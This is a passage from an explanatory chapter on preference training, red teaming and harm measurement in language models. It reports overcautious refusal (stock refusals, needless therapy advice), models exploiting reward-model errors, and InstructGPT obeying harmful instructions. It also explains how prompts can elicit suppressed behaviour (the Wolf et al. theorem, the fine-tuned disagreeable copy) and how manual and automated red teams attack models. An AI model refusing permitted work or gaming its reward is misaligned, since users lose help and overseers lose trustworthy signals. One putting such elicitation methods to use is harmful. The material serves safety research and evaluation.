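The three-reply example confirms this. At β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.806/0.50) = 0.48 for the polite reply and log(0.016/0.20) = −2.52 for the insult. The difference is 3, which equals the gap between their rewards.

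DPO needs only the comparisons and a frozen copy of the starting model. It uses no reward model or value function, and the model writes no answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO applies the KL limit through the frozen copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the change is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

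Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using 6-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%. The comparison on dialogue was weaker, because they used a PPO model that somebody else had trained and could not get it to outperform an ordinary base model. On this evidence, DPO is at least as good as PPO for small models and much simpler to run.

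DPO can also miss the ideal, because its loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less probable, as when the preferred answer drops to half its old probability and the rejected one to a tenth. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be better or worse. Most pairs also have only one label. If an insult appears in only one comparison and is rejected there, the loss keeps falling as the insult's probability approaches zero, whatever β is, so the model can move further from its starting point than the choice of β suggests.

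### Keeping the best of several answers

Rejection sampling is simpler still. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best. Doing this for every request is usually called best-of-N and leaves the language model unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can do it once and train the model to imitate the best answers.

In the parcel example, best-of-N returns an insult only if all N replies are insults, which has a probability of 0.2^N. With N = 4, the probabilities are 0.938 for the polite reply, 0.061 for the evasive one and 0.0016 for the insult. These are close to the ideal solution's probabilities at β = 0.5. The average reward is 0.934, and the best possible reward at the same KL divergence is less than a thousandth higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N also came close to the best possible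 trade-off between reward and divergence with real models, on a safety dataset and on summaries. That limit assumes a perfect reward model.

The disadvantage of best-of-128 is that the model must write 128 answers for each one the user sees. In the dialogue experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, further samples stopped helping at roughly 128. Imitating the winning answers moves this computation into training, but it discards the information about what was wrong with the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues tried a related shortcut, training only on the preferred answer from each human comparison, and it barely improved the summaries.

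### Can a prompt bring back a suppressed behaviour?

Most users will never see an answer that appears once in a million replies, but users choose the prompt, and some prompts can make that answer much more likely. This is because the ideal solution reweights the starting model's answers to each prompt. Suppose the customer's complaint appears in a comedy script about the rudest shop in town. The starting model might then give the insult a probability of 0.90 and the other two replies 0.05 each. With the same rewards and β = 0.5, training reduces the insult's probability to 0.038, about 40 times its probability after the plain complaint.

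Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved source, with weight 1 − α. A prompt then works like evidence about which of the two is writing:

odds of the ill-behaved source = α / (1 − α) × P(prompt | ill-behaved) / P(prompt | well-behaved)

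The attacker writes a prompt out of sentences that the ill-behaved source would produce. Suppose the logarithm of the last ratio grows by at least d per sentence, on average. After n sentences the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(nd), which eventually outweighs any α above zero. To state the result, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and assume that the ill-behaved source never averages above some negative level. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model within ε of that level, with a length in sentences of

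( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. With α = e^−18 (about 1 in 66 million), d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If developers made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. Best-of-N adds log N / d, which is about one sentence for N = 128. An instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, protects better because the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own refusals help in the same way during a conversation.

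Wolf and colleagues describe their result as covering any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but their proof relies on stronger assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of a well-behaved source and an ill-behaved one. The proof also assumes that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and that its sentences remain distinguishable from those of the well-behaved source however long the prompt becomes, though a version of the theorem allows the difference to shrink slowly. A persistent villainous persona meets these assumptions. Occasional insults followed by a return to politeness don't, so the theorem doesn't show that a prompt could make such insults frequent.

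Training might also reduce d. If the well-behaved source includes many conversations in which a rude user gets a civil reply, rude sentences from a user are only weak evidence for the ill-behaved source. But from their measurements, Wolf and colleagues estimate that d was about five times as high in an RLHF-trained Llama model as in a base model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

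An attacker has no direct access to the ill-behaved source. To test whether a substitute would work, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as a prompt for the original model. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The method also worked for hostility to immigration. A model can pick up these attitudes from the tone of a text, but dangerous technical advice may be harder to elicit this way.

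The theorem applies to a model with frozen parameters, and to best-of-N when it has to return one of the N answers. It does not apply to a service as a whole if the service uses a separate filter and sends a fixed refusal when every answer fails. An attacker would then also have to get past the filter, which can itself make mistakes.

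## How are toxic outputs elicited by hand, and how are they used?

Training has little direct effect on a harmful answer that never appears in the data developers collect. Ordinary requests rarely bring out a model's worst answers, so developers pay people to write requests that do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in unusual detail how Anthropic did this between November 2021 and June 2022.

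### The task

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers suggested a few topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before starting. The researchers didn't define "harmful" in the instructions because they thought the idea was too complex and subjective, and preferred to rely on the workers' judgement.

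After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The worker therefore had two chances per message to get a harmful reply, and each choice gave Anthropic a labelled comparison. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task of five conversations.

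The workers made 38,961 attempts against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, with four types of model at each size. Anthropic assigned each worker to a model at random and did not tell them which one.

| Model type | How it produced replies | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model with one sample conversation in its prompt | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 21,957 |
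| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the worker saw the 2 that scored as least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | The prompted model after reinforcement learning on the same scores | 7,871 |

*Attempts against each type of model, all sizes together (Ganguli and colleagues).*

### From choices to safer models

Suppose a worker asks the model for help in humiliating a colleague, and it gives two replies, one offering suggestions and the other changing the subject. The worker picks the first as more harmful, so the second becomes the preferred answer for training. A reward model then learns from the pair with the same loss as InstructGPT's, but a high score means "less harmful".

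Anthropic took these pairs from the attempts on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which is why that model alone received 17,739 attempts. At one to four turns each, those attempts would give about 18,000 to 71,000 pairs. Workers could also show how strongly they preferred one reply. According to Anthropic's companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike.

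A model can be harmless by refusing every request, so comparing replies only for harm is not enough. In a separate task, workers asked the assistant for ordinary help and chose the more helpful of two replies. The reward model learned from both the harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, although Ganguli and colleagues call its output a harmlessness score.

Rejection sampling uses this score to choose which replies the worker sees. Suppose half of the prompted model's replies to a message would be harmful, and the reward model always ranks replies correctly. A worker who sees two random replies has a 75% chance of finding a harmful one. A worker who sees the best 2 of 16 finds one only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 4,000 tries. If 90% of replies would be harmful, showing the best 2 of 16 lowers the chance only from 99% to 51%. Rejection sampling protects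 much less against a message that nearly always draws a harmful reply.

RLHF instead uses the same reward model during training. Anthropic paired each language model with a reward model of the same size, so larger RLHF models were also trained with larger reward models.

### Which models were hardest to provoke?

Ganguli and colleagues measured each attempt by the worker's rating and by the lowest harmlessness score among the assistant's replies. On the second measure, a single bad reply could give the whole conversation a bad score.

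The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to provoke by both the workers' ratings and the harmlessness scores, but their replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. By harmlessness score, larger RLHF models were harder to provoke than smaller ones, and the largest did as well as the models that used rejection sampling. The other three types of model showed no trend with size.

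Prompting made little or no difference when people tried to elicit toxic outputs by hand. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had clearly reduced toxicity in their earlier tests, especially for the largest model. They suggest that the fixed prompts in RealToxicityPrompts may be less adversarial than a person in conversation. A person can also respond to what the model has just written, so a safety measure that reduces toxicity on a fixed list of prompts may do almost nothing against someone who keeps trying.

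The finding about RLHF and size needs more caution because Ganguli's team measured it with the reward model's harmlessness score, which RLHF trains a model to raise. That score would rise even if the model had partly learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which larger models may do better. The workers' ratings didn't depend on the reward model, and they showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Attempts that workers rated as more successful did tend to get worse harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely among attempts with the same rating.

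The ratings also varied between raters. Ganguli's team asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations, half of them with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker's ratings.

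Random disagreement would largely average out over the 2,292 or more attempts on each RLHF model, so it probably didn't hide a large improvement, but a shift in workers' standards might have. A worker who has got nowhere for three turns may count a mildly rude fourth reply as a success, but consider the same reply from an easier model a poor result. The evidence that rejection sampling helped is therefore fairly good, since both measures show it, but the claim that RLHF works better on larger models depends on a score that favours RLHF.

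Neither method made the models safe. Both raised the average harmlessness score, but many replies from these models still scored as very harmful.

### What the pairs contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the preference data that Anthropic published from this work. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 replies marked as the less harmful of a pair. In only 11.8% did the assistant do what a developer would want, by declining for safety reasons or explaining why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the other reply was worse.

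Training on these labels rewards a confused reply over a harmful one far more often than it rewards a good refusal, even though the labels are not wrong. This may partly explain why rejection sampling produced evasive replies. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on the full dataset with DPO, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% when they used only the helpfulness data. Some of these outputs apologised for not understanding the question. The audit had only one annotator per reply, so its exact percentages are uncertain, but moderate errors would not change the overall pattern.

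Choosing the more harmful reply also steers the conversation in a harmful direction, so later pairs often come from conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. Anthropic's companion paper says this made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. It recommends that other developers have workers choose the better reply instead.

Anthropic also used the red team's prompts without the choices. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answered each red-team prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times. The researchers used these revisions for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also told the crowdworkers who compared the models to prefer a thoughtful harmless answer over an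 evasive one, a distinction that the original red-team task did not make.

A third use is to train classifiers that mark a reply as offensive, as was done with the conversations Xu and colleagues collected from people goading chatbots. Developers can use such a classifier as a filter or to judge later attacks.

### What the workers did not try

About 80% of the attempts came from some 50 of the 324 workers, who averaged more than 600 each. Some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted statistically for the workers' skill, the harmfulness of their plans and the platform they used, though this adjustment can't account for attacks that nobody thought of.

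Paying workers by the task encouraged repetition. Some reused a sentence pattern, changing a word or two each time, which let them produce many attempts quickly, but the researchers learned little from them. Crowdworker pay for the whole dataset was roughly $60,000, or about $1.50 per attempt, including the repetitive ones.

Reviewers assigned subject tags to the 1,000 conversations they had rated. The five most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attempts in the last group succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Toxicity scores also tend to miss this sort of harm. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were among the less common subjects. Reviewers tagged many conversations "other", so the list of 20 subjects did not cover everything the workers tried.

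None of the attempts asked for harmful computer code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues could have suggested it in the instructions but wanted to leave room for creativity. Their own staff had also found a class of successful attacks on the RLHF models that does not appear in the published data. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell dangerous instructions from plausible nonsense. If they couldn't, they may have labeled the pairs incorrectly.

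It is hard to say whose ideas of harm the data reflect, partly because only 115 of the 324 workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 described themselves as white, 10 as Black, 3 as Asian and 1 as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. None was under 25 and 2 were 65 or older. About 64% had at least a college degree, compared with 33% of the US population in the census figure Ganguli and colleagues cite. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether a worker's background affected the attacks. It also does not show who the 50 most active workers were, even though they wrote most of the data.

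Recruiting a more varied group would help, but the instructions also affect what a red team finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, to ask for different harms at different levels of detail. A language model followed each version, making 22,500 attempts in all against five other models or copies of itself. In their statistical model, changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

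Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The rate was 15.1% for instructions that defined harm and 18.7% for those that didn't. But the examples and definitions came with particular sets of instructions, which may have differed in other ways that affected the results. People may also respond to instructions differently from a language model. Still, Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team may find few harms of some kind because its instructions led it to look for others. This fits the absence of attacks on code in Anthropic's red-team data.

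The usual kind of red teaming may also be poorly suited to finding some harms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that an adversarial framing tends to sideline stereotypes, the treatment of dialects and the exclusion of non-Western ways of thinking. A worker trying to provoke one terrible reply has no reason to notice that a model is slightly less helpful to speakers of a certain dialect. This difference would show up only in a comparison of many ordinary conversations.

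### Collecting training data and testing a finished model

Anthropic took training pairs from the red-team attempts on its largest prompted model and used the attempts on the rejection-sampling and RLHF models to measure how well the training had worked. Other red teams only test a finished model, and the developer may respond to their findings by adding a filter or delaying a release, without training on the conversations.

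Training needs many examples and, for each bad reply, a better one. Adding a single new attack to tens of thousands of pairs has little effect. In a test, one serious failure can be the most important result, even if nobody can say what the model should have replied. A test also needs attacks that are new to the model. If a developer trains a model on a set of attacks and then tests it on the same set, the result may show only that the model has learned to resist those attacks.

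This separation is easy to lose because, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out, developers use the harmful outputs from red teaming both to reduce harm and to build safety benchmarks. Once Anthropic had published its data, any other developer could train on it, so a later model's good performance on the same prompts would be weak evidence of safety. Dinan and colleagues avoided this problem by having people make new attacks on each retrained classifier.

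A low attack success rate also depends on how hard people tried. An hour of attempts by people new to the model is a much weaker test than a month of work by people who have seen its earlier versions fail.

### Automated red teams

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so researchers soon asked language models to do it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to write questions, a chatbot based on Gopher to answer them, and a classifier to mark offensive answers. They fine-tuned the classifier, a smaller version of Gopher, on the human-written attacks collected by Xu and colleagues.

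The simplest approach was to ask the model for a list of questions. It produced 500,000 without anyone having to write one by hand. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that was still 18,444 failures. Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the rate in three ways. They put successful questions in the prompt as examples, fine-tuned the question-writing model on them, and used reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

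Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because the model kept repeating one pattern that worked. Perez and colleagues had included a KL penalty to prevent this, as in RLHF. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less successful.

Automated red teams are usually measured by how often their attacks succeed and how varied their prompts are. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Its main measure of variety is 1 minus Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how much each prompt repeats the wording of the others. A high score for variety does not guarantee that the prompts cover many kinds of harm, because a hundred differently worded prompts can all ask for the same harmful thing.

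Perez and colleagues compared their model-written questions with 2,598 opening questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. With a suitable KL penalty, the questions from reinforcement learning were as successful and varied as the human ones. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest method. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and models find different failures, so a developer should use both.

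A program can also find harms that no single conversation would reveal. In another experiment, Perez and colleagues generated many questions about different groups of people and found that, on average, the chatbot discussed some groups more offensively than others. This partly addresses the complaint that red teaming overlooks stereotypes, if somebody thinks to look for them.

Later work has made the attacking models much more successful, but success still conflicts with variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender in turn. Each successful attack produced a preference pair for the defender in which a short refusal beat the harmful answer. To prevent over-refusal, Tava added pairs in which a normal answer to a harmless request beat a refusal. The defender learned from these pairs by DPO, and none needed hand labeling.

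The attacker's reward depended only on success. After 24 updates in each of three runs, its first attempt at a harmful goal succeeded 58 to 81 percentage points more often against the original defender. Its attacks on the same goal kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety, which Tava measured as the average distance between them in a numerical representation of meaning. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, so a short period of training may not reduce it. The exact figures are provisional because the test covered only 26 goals and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. But Perez and colleagues also saw variety fall, with different models and another training algorithm.

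A narrow range of attacks matters more when the results become training data, because a model trained on a thousand versions of one attack may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar limit in an attacker model. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. Its successful attacks also became slightly less varied. Rewarding variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made other training runs collapse.

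### Do automated red teams beat people?

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a website run by their company, Dreadnode. Its users try to get past a language model's protections in 30 security puzzles, for example by getting it to reveal hidden information. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. A user's chance of solving a puzzle was 47.6% when working only by hand and 69.5% when automating at least some of the attempts.

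These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could program an attack are likely to have been more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also identified automation partly by the number of requests, initially labelling sessions with 10 or fewer as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up after a few tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The median user made 18 attempts, which at that rate would produce at least one success about 30% of the time, while 1,000 attempts would almost always produce one.

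People were sometimes faster than automation on puzzles that called for a creative idea. About half of the cases with automation also included work by hand. Users who combined the two succeeded 63.1% of the time, and those who only automated succeeded 76.9% of the time. Users may have switched methods on the puzzles they found hardest, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement lowered the success rate. The puzzles also test security rather than toxicity, so the result may not apply to insults or harmful advice.

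Other comparisons use attack methods or prompts that people devised earlier, without having people attack the model live. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that picks attack methods from a library and can also propose new ones. Against one of Meta's Llama models, its success rate was 75% with only human-devised methods and 78% with only machine-proposed ones. With both, the paper reports 82% in one place and 86% in another. *AutoRed* (2025) compares machine-written prompts with four fixed sets written by people. A fixed set is a weak substitute for a human red team because its writers can't respond to the model, and developers may already have trained the model to resist its prompts.

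None of these studies gave people and programs equal time against the same model and then counted the kinds of harm each found. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the two on success and variety in future work. Current evidence suggests that programs produce more successful attacks, mainly because they can make so many attempts, but it does not show that they find a wider range of harms.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate, but only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave no definition. Only 11 measured the variety of the attacks.

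Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. For Llama 3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The first classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. The classifiers also gave conflicting results on which model was easier to attack, although the human annotator found little difference. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between two red teams could come entirely from the choice of evaluator.

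## How much less harmful do the answers become?

InstructGPT's answers were much better than GPT-3's but only a little less harmful. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to get it to follow instructions, labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training labels had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it.

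InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article. The gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues say in one place that truthful and informative answers doubled, but elsewhere call the gain small but significant. The second description is probably closer, because they thank two of the test's developers for pointing out that the test's automatic scores overstated the gains.

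These comparisons provide little evidence about harm. Labelers marked several kinds of harm, but harmful answers to customers' prompts were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models. The 85% mostly measures how well InstructGPT did what customers asked.

### Obedience and harmlessness

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts. They took prompts evenly from all levels of toxicity and varied the instruction that came with each prompt.

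| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | About as toxic |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

*Toxicity under three instructions (Ouyang and colleagues).*

Labelers who rated outputs for 1,729 of the prompts confirmed the first two results. The three results suggest that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, rather than less inclined to produce toxic language. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, so the instruction only loosely influences its output. InstructGPT follows instructions much more closely, whether they ask for respectful or toxic text. This fits the rule OpenAI gave its labelers for the training data, which put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that, in most cases, they do what the user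 asks even if it could cause harm.

The model's tendency to follow instructions is still useful to a company that writes the prompt for its own chatbot, because one sentence asking for respectful answers now has some effect. But a user who can write part of the prompt can use the same tendency to get disrespectful answers.

In the human ratings, the least toxic model was the supervised fine-tuned one, which had no training on preferences. Labelers also liked its continuations least and thought they followed on from the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken text. If so, its low toxicity isn't much of an achievement, but the ratings still don't show that the preference stage made the model less toxic than supervised fine-tuning had.

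InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to paired sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender. An unbiased model would assign each sentence 50%, which is an entropy of 1 bit. A model that assigned 90% to one of them would have an entropy of 0.47 bits and count as more biased. When InstructGPT was instructed to be respectful, its entropy fell, which means more bias on this measure. However, entropy falls whenever a model becomes more certain, whether it favours the stereotyped sentence or the other one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern, so the instruction may have made the model more certain without making it more biased towards stereotypes.

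### Toxicity in 62 models

InstructGPT is one model family from one developer. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, measured toxicity in 62 models and 17 languages. They built their prompts much as Gehman and colleagues had, but used the first halves of web documents instead of sentences, so the average prompt is about 400 tokens. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts per language, and Perspective API scored them. The researchers tested the models without the filters that companies add to public services.

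Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281. Instruction-tuned models, which have had supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, scored 0.40 standard deviations lower, and preference-tuned models 0.43 lower. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from a base model would be higher than one from a preference-tuned model about 62% of the time. The instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, so a random score from an instruction-tuned model would be higher than one from a preference-tuned model about 50.6% of the time.

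On average, models that had only learned to follow instructions already showed nearly all of the reduction. But the three groups contain different models, built by different companies from different pretraining text, so the averages do not show what happens when a developer adds preference training to a particular model. Individual scores also varied widely. Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, which had preference training, had the lowest score, 0.078, while one base model scored 0.328. The average difference between models with preference training and those trained only to follow instructions is probably small because many developers collect preferences about helpfulness but few collect them about harm.

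Jain and colleagues had better evidence on the choice of algorithm, because they compared models that other developers had trained on the same preference data with PPO, DPO, or the more recent KTO or IPO. The models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The differences in toxicity were all below 0.1 standard deviations. Jain and colleagues infer that the data may matter more than the algorithm. That is plausible, but their experiment held the data constant, so it can't show how much the data matter.

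Jain and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemma 7B that had learned from different data, one from human preferences and the other from AI feedback, both in English only. The version with AI feedback was less toxic in English but more toxic in the other languages. The two versions came from different developers and differed in more than who gave the labels. The researchers also point out that a model's toxicity judgments may be closer to Perspective's than a person's are, which would bias this test in favor of AI feedback.

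Preference training weakened the link between a toxic prompt and a toxic continuation. The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for base models and 0.49 for preference-tuned ones. Among highly toxic prompts, it was only 0.16 for preference-tuned models, so the continuation's toxicity depended little on the prompt's. Instruction-tuned models behaved similarly, with correlations of 0.44 overall and 0.18 on highly toxic prompts.

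English-language safety training carried over only partly to other languages. The average toxicity score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.197 in the languages with the most text available to 0.216 in those with the least. All three multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared were highly toxic in Hindi and Czech, and least toxic in Russian and Dutch. They suggest that the models had too little pretraining text and safety training in Hindi. Differences this small could also come from Perspective, which may not score every language equally strictly.

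The smallest of those multilingual models seemed the least toxic, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and shorter text is less likely to contain anything toxic.

### Harmless by refusing

A model can be harmless by refusing everything. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) describes a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's first large attempt to train for both qualities together. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This makes sense, because when someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison did much better, favouring help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful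 ones.

Training a language model on the combined score was harder. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is much easier to learn than helping, because one stock refusal scores well on almost any red-team prompt, while each helpful answer must address a different question. The comparisons probably made this worse, since the less harmful reply in Anthropic's red-team pairs was often just evasive or confused.

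Some conflict is unavoidable, because a model often can't tell what a request is for. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Let p be the probability that the user wants to hurt someone, h the value of a good answer to an honest user, and c the damage that the same answer does in the wrong hands. If refusing is worth 0, answering is better than refusing when

(1 − p) × h > p × c, or p < h / (h + c)

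If answering a harmful request does four times as much damage as answering an innocent one does good, the model should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above 20%. If it does 19 times as much, the limit is 5%. Penalizing harm more heavily in the preference labels therefore lowers the limit, and the model refuses more requests, both harmful and innocent. To make the model answer fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer innocent ones, training has to make it better at telling the two apart, or better at writing answers that are useful to honest users and nearly useless to others.

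Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They took an open Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and applied DPO with different sets of preference data.

| Preference data | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
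| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, one after the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| Both, mixed together | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

*Results after DPO. The win rate is against the starting model. The last two rows give the range over three runs that built their pairs from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers per prompt (Huang and colleagues).*

Training for helpfulness alone made the model more harmful, just as InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. Training for safety alone nearly doubled the share of harmless answers, but the model then lost to its starting version on helpfulness in almost two-thirds of comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a shortcut, which is to refuse with templates that contain almost no information. More than 30% of the answers they sampled for prompts about harmful subjects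 got the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not help.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts themselves make it hard for an answer to be both safe and helpful. If somebody asks only for a way into a neighbour's house, a safe answer can hardly be helpful, however many answers the model tries. The researchers therefore have a language model combine such a prompt with a legitimate request. The combined prompt might ask how burglars get into a neighbour's house and which locks would stop them. The model being trained then answers several versions of the combined prompt many times. To improve helpfulness, the researchers keep a version only if some of its answers are safe and others are not, and pair the most helpful safe answer with the least helpful unsafe one for DPO. A stock refusal is no longer the easiest way to produce the preferred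 answer, because it must compete with safe answers that address the legitimate part of the question. They report an average gain of 4.6% across the objectives when training on both kinds of data at once.

The combined prompts may well help, but the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was already less severe than Huang and colleagues suggest by calling it zero-sum. Simply mixing the two kinds of data gave more than 99% harmless answers and a model slightly more helpful than the one they started from. Its win rate was about 54%, compared with 68% from training on helpfulness alone. The order of training also seems to matter a good deal, since the model was less helpful when the same kinds of data were applied one after the other.

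### Current rates

A model can raise its harmless rate by refusing more requests, so that rate means little without an over-refusal rate. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 30, 2026, reports both for requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless rate is the share of requests violating Anthropic's rules that the model answered or declined without facilitating the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined.

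| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
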